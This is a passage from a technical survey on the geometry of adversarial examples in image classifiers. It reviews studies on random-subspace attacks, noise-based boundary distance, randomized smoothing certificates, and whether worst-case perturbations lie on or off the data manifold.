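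These networks are old. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the same scaling on ResNet50, a later ImageNet network, and on smaller networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They set a maximum perturbation length instead of searching for the shortest perturbation, ran a standard attack within a random subspace, and recorded how often the network then gave a wrong label. For ResNet50, they used 10,000 images and defined each subspace by randomly choosing which pixel values the attack could change. The success curves for different m nearly coincided once they multiplied the maximum length by √(m/D), as the linear calculation predicts.

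They also limited the largest change to any single pixel value instead of the total length. The curves then lined up after multiplying by m/D, without the square root. A linear model explains this too, because each additional pixel value the attack can change lets it move the score further by the same amount on average. Under this limit, success fell substantially only when the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the pixel values.

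These experiments tested only convolutional networks, so it is an assumption that the boundaries of transformers, which are now common in image recognition, are equally flat.

### The shortest perturbation along the manifold

The formula $\rho_S = \rho\,\|g\|/\|P_S g\|$ holds for any subspace, random or not. If S is the tangent space at x, then $\|P_T g\|^2/\|g\|^2$ is the tangent share α of the gradient g, so for a linear boundary

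$$\rho_T = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

Similarly, the shortest normal perturbation has length $\rho/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. The table lists these lengths as multiples of ρ for D = 3,072 and d = 26, along with the typical length of Gaussian noise that changes the decision in 1% of draws.

| Tangent share α | Shortest tangent perturbation | Shortest normal perturbation | Isotropic noise, 1% errors | Tangent noise, 1% errors |
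|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/D = 0.85% | 10.9 | 1.00 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 24 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 24 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 24 | 2.2 |

The column for isotropic noise is constant, so we can't find α by comparing the lengths of random and worst-case perturbations. Two networks can have the same gap between these lengths even if the direction to the nearest boundary is along the manifold for one and perpendicular to it for the other.

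Noise confined to the tangent space does depend on α. When α = 1, it needs to be only about twice as long as the worst-case perturbation to cause 1% errors, because it spreads over 26 directions instead of 3,072. The factor √D therefore becomes √d.

For Bordt and colleagues' digit classifiers, the shortest tangent perturbation should be about 3.2 times as long as the worst-case one after ordinary training (α of about 10%) and 1.5 times as long after adversarial training (α of about 46%). These factors are rough because the α values are averages and concern one class's score rather than the difference between two. If the manifold is curved, a tangent step that long may also leave it, and a path that stays on the manifold could reach a different part of the boundary.

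If α is well below 1, an attack of limited length should succeed less often when it must stay on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found 90% fewer adversarial errors under that restriction, on an artificial visual task whose true boundary they knew.

### From noise errors to boundary distance

For a flat boundary, the error rate under noise determines exactly how far away the boundary is. Only the noise component toward the boundary matters. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever D is, so noise crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−ρ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Solving for the distance gives

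$$\rho = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to ask whether worst-case perturbations are surprisingly short. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise would be 0.17 in three dimensions, but it is 5.54 for a 32×32 colour image, about 24 times the distance to the boundary.

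Lowering the error rate does little to change this.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary | Noise length (5.54) divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| one in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

A network that makes an error on one in a billion noisy copies of an input can still make an error on a point only about a ninth as far from that input as the noisy copies are. Someone who tested the network on a few thousand noisy copies would find no errors.

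To check the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an iterative attack. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained with and without noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries further away than the formula predicted from its noise errors.

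The formula applies to one boundary at a time. In one of the paper's examples, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a distance of 0.25 to that boundary. An attack targeting that class succeeded at a distance of 0.19, reasonably close to the prediction. But another attack on the same photograph, which could target any class, reached "indri" (a lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. So even if noise rarely causes one particular error, the boundary to another class may be much closer.

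### Boundaries that break the rule

High dimension alone doesn't make the worst-case perturbation short. Suppose the network's decision is correct everywhere within a distance of 5.71 from the image and wrong everywhere beyond it. With D = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise vectors are at least that long, so the error rate is 1%. The nearest error is also 5.71 away, so the worst-case perturbation is no shorter than typical noise. In another network, a thin spike of misclassified points could reach almost to the clean image, and random noise would almost never land in it.

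The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the noisy images. If a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. In the sphere example, the typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, although the clean image is 5.71 from one. Ford and colleagues measured this median for five networks and found it close to the limit. Keeping noisy images further from errors would require lowering the error rate in noise.

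They suggest using noise to check claims of robustness to worst-case perturbations. Several published defences had made errors harder for attacks to find without moving them further from the inputs, and none of these defences improved accuracy in noise. But the check can also reject a real improvement. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood larger worst-case perturbations but did no better in noise, which they attribute to its decision boundary being far from flat.

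### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the link between noise and distance to derive a robustness guarantee that needs no assumption about the boundary. They replace any base classifier f with a smoothed classifier F, which assigns to x the class that f most often assigns to x + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

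Suppose f gives the most common class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then F gives the same answer for every perturbation of x shorter than

$$\rho_F = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two classes this is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which for $p_A$ = 99% and σ = 0.1 is again 0.23.

The proof looks for the f that would do most damage. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the original cloud the right class with probability $p_A$, the one that does worst on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability for the right class falls to

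$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other f does at least as well.

The guarantee covers F but not f. If f misclassifies a thin region 0.001 from the image, the vote hardly changes, so F is safe there even though f is not. F and f are the same classifier only when f is linear with two classes, and in that case $\rho_F$ is exactly the distance to the boundary.

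In practice, one has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which limits the guarantee. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The radius grows only slowly with more samples. The noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 388σ, roughly a hundred times that radius.

Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that F labels correctly and is guaranteed to label the same way under any perturbation within the given radius.

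| Guaranteed radius | σ | Typical noise length | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of F without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 388 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 brightness levels out of 255 each. The guarantee holds in every direction, including those along the manifold, but it requires f to recognize photographs under noise about 130 to 190 times as long as the guaranteed radius (about 100 times for a radius of 2.0).

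The guaranteed radius can grow with image resolution even though its formula doesn't contain D. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate a higher σ before their content disappears. For example, if every pixel is replaced by a 2×2 block of copies, averaging each block halves the noise, so σ can double without any loss of information. The guaranteed radius and the distances between images then both double, so smoothing is no weaker for the larger images.

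### Networks that withstand much longer random perturbations

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and adversarial perturbations image by image. They trained a separate convolutional network to distinguish each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss and moved along it until the network's label changed. They drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that adversarial perturbation. In high dimensions, nearly all such random perturbations are almost as long as the radius. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of German traffic signs and two ready-made ImageNet networks, but for ImageNet they report only the factor of 10.

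The table gives the percentage of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the label. For the datasets split into pairs, the percentage is a median over pairs.

| Dataset | D | √D | 2 times attack length | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 52 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
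| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 388 | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 388 | – | – | 1.4% |

The gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images. An image counts as changed if even one of its 2,000 random perturbations changes the label, so the chance that any single perturbation does so is much lower than the figures in the table. For one photograph of an aeroplane, 4 of the 2,000 perturbations at 10 times the attack length changed the label. Random perturbations of a given relative length were also least effective on ImageNet, where √D is largest.

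These networks are still less robust to random perturbations than they would be if the decision boundary were flat and at distance ρ, the attack's length, from the image. For D = 3,072, a random perturbation ten times as long as ρ crosses such a boundary with a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million. With 2,000 draws per image, at least one would cross it for 0.003% of images, far below the measured 41%.

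The likely reason is that the attack didn't find the shortest perturbation. It followed a straight line along the gradient at the original image and tested lengths in steps of about 0.02. Sutton and colleagues call the result an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 61% of the attack length, random noise would have an even chance of changing an image's label at least once in 2,000 draws. For a photograph of a cat, the attack length was 1.94, but 4.15% of random perturbations of length 19.4 changed the label. On a flat boundary, that error rate implies a distance of only 0.61. Curvature could also contribute, but Ford and colleagues used an iterative attack and found distances much closer to the flat prediction.

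### How many random samples would find an error?

Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary at distance ρ and a random point in a ball of radius r > ρ,

$$P(\text{label changes}) \le \frac12\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{r^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

They conclude that the number of random samples needed to detect a nearby boundary grows exponentially with D. This is correct if r is a fixed multiple of ρ. But if the standard deviation σ of the noise on each coordinate is fixed, r grows as σ√D and the bound approaches $\tfrac12 e^{-\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, which doesn't depend on D and so no longer implies exponential growth.

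They apply the same criticism to defences based on random noise, including randomized smoothing. The criticism is valid when someone uses noise to search for errors of f. But smoothing only has to estimate how often f predicts each class under noise, and its guarantee is about F, so it doesn't need to find those errors.

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and found that nearly as many images as before could still be attacked, while strong noise lowered accuracy. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with Gaussian noise moderately increased the distance to the boundary. The results disagree partly because Sutton and colleagues counted every image they could attack with a perturbation of length up to 5. Most boundaries were already within about 1.5 of the image, so they could move outward considerably without changing that count.

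The attack lengths are inconclusive. The mean length on test images, averaged over nine pairs of classes, was 0.91 without noise in training, 0.51 with weak noise and 0.82 with stronger noise. Weak noise may have brought the boundary closer to the images or made the gradient point more directly at a boundary that hadn't moved.

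## Do worst-case perturbations leave the manifold too?

Worst-case perturbations also point mostly off the data manifold. In the ordinary image classifiers that researchers have measured, roughly 90% or more of a worst-case perturbation's energy is normal to the manifold. Classifiers can also make errors on the manifold, but reaching those errors usually takes a larger perturbation.

### Why harmless noise does not make normal directions safe

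Classifiers often tolerate a lot of random noise, which is almost entirely normal to the manifold, but they may still be vulnerable in some normal directions. Noise spreads its energy over thousands of these directions, while an attack can concentrate its energy in one. Tolerance to noise therefore doesn't imply that the perturbations that fool a classifier must run along the manifold.

Suppose D = 3,072 and the decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to a single normal direction u, and 0.5 away from the image. Noise with σ = 0.1 is about 11 times as long as the distance to the boundary, but only about one draw in 3.5 million crosses it. A step of 0.5 along u is enough to reach it. Even if 100 perpendicular normal directions each had a boundary 0.5 away, only about one draw in 35,000 would cross any of them.

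Another problem with the inference is that it would show that tangent directions are harmless. If u were a tangent direction, the noise would cause errors exactly as rarely.

For a flat boundary, the worst-case perturbation has the same tangent share as the gradient, α. If a network treated all directions alike, α would be d/D, so its worst-case perturbations would be over 99% normal here. A mostly normal perturbation therefore shows that the network is especially sensitive in normal directions only if the perturbation's tangent share is below d/D.

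### The size of the region around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trace much of the vulnerability to the codimension, D−d. To withstand every perturbation shorter than ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a D-dimensional tube of radius ε around each class's d-dimensional manifold.

Clean training images all lie at the centre of this tube, but nearly all of its volume is far from the data. Around a flat manifold, the fraction of the volume within 90% of the tube's radius is $0.9^{D-d}$, or about $10^{-139}$ for $D-d = 3{,}046$.

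Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that training on balls around the images covers the tube inefficiently. If the manifold is flat, a point at height h above it and sideways distance t from a training image lies in that image's ball only if t² + h² ≤ ε². At h = 0.9ε, t can be at most 0.44ε. Covering the manifold at that height therefore takes roughly $2.3^d$ times as many balls as covering the manifold itself, or about 2.4 billion times as many for d = 26.

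However, a large codimension doesn't necessarily make a classifier vulnerable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training image, avoid this problem. If the closest training image of the right class is at distance δ from x, and every image of another class is at least L from x, the triangle inequality guarantees the right label for any perturbation shorter than (L−δ)/2. D does not appear in this limit. High codimension provides many directions in which a classifier could be steep, but something about training has to make it steep there.

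### Slopes left over from initialization

One cause is the initial weights, which training leaves in place in directions where the data don't vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that these weights can be enough for an attack. Their data lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace through the origin. The network computes

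$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(0,\, w_i\cdot x),$$

where each $u_i$ is fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and training changes only the $w_i$, whose entries start with variance 1/D.

At a point x on the subspace, only the k active units, those with positive input, contribute to the gradient. Its normal part is the sum of $u_i P_N w_i$ over these units. Which units are active depends only on the tangent weights, so the normal weights are still independent random vectors. The expected energy of their sum is (k/m)(D−d)/D. The theorem guarantees at least half of that:

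$$\|P_N \nabla f(x)\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k(D-d)}{2mD}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-(D-d)/16}$. If half the units are active, D = 3,072 and d = 26, the normal gradient has a typical length of 0.70 and a guaranteed length of 0.50. If f(x) = 1 and the slope stayed constant, a normal step of about 1.4 would reach the boundary. An input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has length 55.

The slope need not stay constant, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a short normal perturbation really does change the label. Its length is at most

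$$8\sqrt2\;|f(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-d}},$$

where k′ is the number of active units that favour the other class. Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every input, because its direction depends only on the normal weights.

This theorem is more useful for showing how the length scales with D than for calculating values for real networks. It requires D−d to be at least 32(m−1) ln(m²D), which limits the network to at most eight hidden units for 32×32 colour images. If a quarter of the units are active and favour the other class, the bound on the length is 45 times the output.

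The leftover slope is proportional to the scale of the initial weights, so making those weights a tenth as large makes the slope a tenth as steep. Melamed and colleagues show that a smaller initialization, or a strong enough penalty on large weights, can make the network significantly more robust to perturbations normal to the data manifold. Their experiments suggest this may also hold for deeper networks.

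As evidence that real data are close to a subspace, they note that 216 principal directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 do so in MNIST. But the theorems apply only when the variance in the remaining directions is exactly zero.

### Normal directions that help separate the classes

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover weights can't be the only cause, because the weights learned from the data outgrow the initial ones if training continues long enough. They study data in K clusters, each on its own flat d-dimensional piece. A random vector with standard deviation τ per coordinate shifts each cluster as a whole.

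The normal part of this shift is constant within a cluster, so it acts on the network like an extra bias. It differs between clusters, which makes it useful for telling the classes apart. Training therefore builds up sensitivity in these normal directions regardless of the initial weights. In simulations with such data, using smaller initial weights or adding weight decay improved robustness only slightly.

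Haldar and colleagues prove that there are normal and tangent perturbations, $z_N$ and $z_T$, that change the label and have lengths of at most order

$$\|z_N\| \lesssim \frac{d}{\sqrt{K}\;\tau\sqrt{D-d}}, \qquad \|z_T\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

if the classes have similar numbers of clusters. They conclude that a larger gap D−d makes the network more vulnerable. But τ√(D−d) is just the typical length of the normal part of a cluster's shift, and their assumptions keep it at order √d or below, however large D becomes. The bound for normal perturbations is then of the same order as the bound for tangent ones, or larger. Both are upper bounds, so the theorem can't establish which kind of perturbation is shorter.

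The contrast is sharper if we measure a perturbation by its largest change to any single coordinate. The normal perturbation then shrinks to zero as D grows, because the same length is spread over more coordinates. But in the simulations the tangent perturbation also shrank to zero, because a random embedding had spread the tangent directions over all the coordinates.

The normal perturbation in the theorem also has a meaningful direction. It subtracts the shifts of the clusters in the input's own class and adds those of the other class. It is perpendicular to every piece of the manifold, yet it moves the input partway toward the other class's clusters. An estimate of the manifold that treated all the clusters as one surface might count this direction as tangent.

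An experiment on MNIST avoids that ambiguity. Haldar and colleagues added a grey border to every digit and varied its width. The border is identical in all the images, so it adds only normal directions. As the border widened, the perturbation length needed to lower a convolutional network's accuracy fell and then levelled off. The added directions carry no information about the digit, so this suggests that the network became vulnerable in directions that are normal by any definition.

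### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose that the decision boundary moves close to the manifold early in training and runs alongside it. Later, they suggest, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

A simple function has this shape. Let t be the position along a flat manifold, z the height above it, and

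$$f(t,z) = h(t) + sz.$$

On the manifold, where z = 0, the label depends only on the sign of h(t). The boundary is the surface z = −h(t)/s. If h stays between −1 and 1 and the normal slope s is 10, every point on the manifold is within 0.1 of the boundary, even if every label is correct. Raising s makes the dimples shallower and the shortest perturbations shorter, without changing any output on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop steep normal slopes because a boundary with shallow dimples bends less and is therefore easier to learn.

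They trained small networks on a line in the plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases the gradients at the data were almost perpendicular to the manifold. A random direction would have a tangent share of one half for the line and two thirds for the plane, so the gradients did favor the normal direction. But the data had a constant normal coordinate of 0.5, which acts as an additional bias, much like a cluster's shift in the data of Haldar and colleagues. If the line or plane had passed through the origin, that coordinate would have been zero and would have had no effect on training.

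For images, Shamir and colleagues estimated tangent spaces with autoencoders and measured how much of a short adversarial perturbation lies in them. The table shows approximate shares of energy, converted from the lengths they report. The last column gives the tangent part's effect on the scores as a percentage of the full perturbation's effect.

| Dataset | D | Assumed d | Tangent share of a random vector | Tangent share of the perturbation | Effect of the tangent part |
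|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% |

The perturbations are more than 90% normal in all three cases, but only those for CIFAR-10 are more normal than a random vector. The MNIST perturbations have nearly four times a random vector's tangent share. The results support the claim that short adversarial perturbations leave the manifold, but give little support to the claim that networks are more sensitive to a typical normal direction than to a typical tangent one. Perturbations can be mostly normal without this difference, because modest slopes in thousands of normal directions add up to a steep slope in one combined direction.

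Shamir and colleagues also searched for perturbations confined to the estimated tangent space or to the normal space. If the boundary is flat and α is the tangent share given above, these should be $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ times as long as an unrestricted perturbation, respectively. The measured lengths are close to these predictions.

| Dataset | Tangent only, predicted | Tangent only, measured | Normal only, predicted | Normal only, measured |
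|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

An attacker who can perturb the input only in directions normal to the manifold needs a perturbation just 2% to 4% longer than an unrestricted attacker would, but one who can use only tangent directions needs a perturbation about four to six times as long as the unrestricted one.

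The two parts also look different. When an attack changed an "8" to a "2", the tangent part darkened the strokes that close the two loops, as a person might to turn one digit into the other. The normal part was much larger and hard to interpret.

### Errors on the manifold itself

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in D = 500 dimensions. Each sphere has dimension d = 499, so the only normal direction is along the radius.

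A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search restricted to the spheres found some. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network with quadratic units shows how this can happen. After a rotation of the axes, it assigns a point to the outer sphere if

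$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 > 1.$$

Here the α_i are coefficients of the network, not tangent shares. At a random point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. At the point where the i-th axis meets the sphere, the sum is α_i alone. If the average is 0.8 but one coefficient is 1.2, the network is right at nearly every random point but wrong where that coefficient's axis meets the sphere. Random test points miss this error because they average over many tangent directions, just as random noise misses a nearby boundary because it averages over many normal directions.

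When the quadratic network was trained on a million points, most of its coefficients were outside the range that rules out errors. With 50 million points, all of them were inside it, so the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that if a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

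$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{D}},$$

which is 0.10 for μ = 1%. This is the flat-boundary formula for noise with σ = 1/√D. Here the data themselves take the place of the noise, because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has that standard deviation.

The result depends on the sphere's high intrinsic dimension. For a 26-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the same formula gives a distance of 0.45 at a 1% error rate. The search found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. If photographs have an intrinsic dimension near the nearest-neighbour estimates, errors on their manifold could be much further from typical images than the sphere results suggest.

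Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were undersampled, and that adversarial examples can exist even if a classifier labels the whole manifold correctly. The normal direction also matters on the spheres. In random two-dimensional slices, the network's boundary was close to the sphere midway between the two classes, which is only 0.15 from the inner sphere. A step straight outward from the inner sphere would therefore usually reach the boundary in a shorter distance than the average step of 0.18 along the surface.

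*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, has evidence of both kinds. As Shamir and colleagues summarize it, ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and those on it are generalization errors. Perfect accuracy on the manifold would remove the on-manifold errors but leave the normal slope s in the dimpled example unchanged.

### Perturbations that combine both directions

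Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, bound the total adversarial risk $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$, the fraction of inputs for which some perturbation shorter than ε leads to an error:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon) \le R_{\mathrm{std}} + R_N(\varepsilon) + R_T(2\varepsilon) + R_{\mathrm{near}}(\varepsilon).$$

- $R_{\mathrm{std}}$ is the error rate without perturbations.
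- $R_N(\varepsilon)$ is the fraction of inputs for which a purely normal perturbation of length up to ε causes an error.
- $R_T(2\varepsilon)$ is the fraction with an error on the manifold within 2ε.
- $R_{\mathrm{near}}(\varepsilon)$ is the fraction that escape all of these but have a point within 2ε on the manifold where a normal perturbation would change the label.

The bound holds if ε is below the manifold's reach. The distance 2ε appears because the perturbed input is within ε of x and within ε of its own nearest point on the manifold.

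The last term is necessary, as the following example proves. The data fill the segment from 0 to 1 in the plane and all have the same label. The boundary runs at height 1 above the segment, far out of reach, except at n spikes where the region with the wrong label extends down to height ε/2. The same happens below the segment. Each spike has width 1/n², so together they cover only 1/n of the segment.

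With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the spikes are about 0.01 apart and cover 1% of the segment. For the other 99% of inputs, a step of 0.1 straight up causes no error, and a step along the segment never causes one for any input. But a step of at most 0.005 sideways and 0.05 up enters a spike, so every input has an adversarial perturbation of length about 0.05. The normal risk is 1%, the tangent risk is zero, and the total risk is 100%.

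Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that the total can be nonzero even when both parts are zero, but in this example the normal risk only approaches zero as n grows. By their theorem, if the normal risk is exactly zero, the total is at most $R_{\mathrm{std}} + R_T(2\varepsilon)$, which is zero here.

The perturbations in this example are still at least 99% normal by energy. They go undetected because normal risk includes only exactly perpendicular steps. An experimenter who tests only exactly normal and exactly tangent steps could therefore miss short perturbations that are very nearly normal.

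A later version of this work, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, tests the bound on real images. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first three terms on the right already added up to more than the total risk. On MNIST they added up to less, so either the unmeasured fourth term is large there or the searches missed some tangent and normal attacks. The search for normal attacks generated many normal vectors and tried each one. If those vectors were close to random, missed attacks are the more likely explanation, because a step in a random direction typically has to be tens of times as long as a step in the best direction.

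### How much depends on the estimated manifold

The disagreement over the spheres arises because they have d = 499 and D−d = 1, while image data are thought to have a small d and a large D−d. Estimation error plays no part, since both sides know the manifold exactly.

Estimation matters more for images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele moved images along the manifold by changing the internal code of a generative model. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* points out that they didn't account for how far this moved the image in input space. Their examples therefore show that on-manifold errors exist, but not how far these errors are from the original images compared with ordinary worst-case perturbations.

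Shamir and colleagues measured distances in input space, but they computed each tangent space at the autoencoder's reconstruction and then used it at the original image. The average distance between image and reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 39 for ImageNet. The adversarial perturbations were shorter, with average lengths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. The mean squared errors in the paper imply smaller reconstruction distances if those errors are averages per pixel value, but for photographs even these distances exceed the perturbations' lengths. The manifold's tangent space could easily change direction over such distances.

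If the estimated tangent space pointed in random directions, any perturbation would look as normal to it as a random vector does. The measured shares for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 3.2% and 3.3%, are close to the random values of 4.2% and 2.4%. We can't tell from these two results whether the network treats all directions nearly alike or the tangent space was poorly estimated.

The generated digits that Bordt and colleagues studied don't have this problem, because their tangent spaces are exact. The ordinary network's gradient on those digits was still about 90% normal to the manifold, so the conclusion for digits doesn't depend on an estimated manifold. The conclusion is less certain for photographs. For the CIFAR-10 perturbations to be mostly tangent, directions missing from the estimated tangent space would have to contain another 47% of the perturbations' energy. Fine texture that the autoencoder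 discards might account for some of that.
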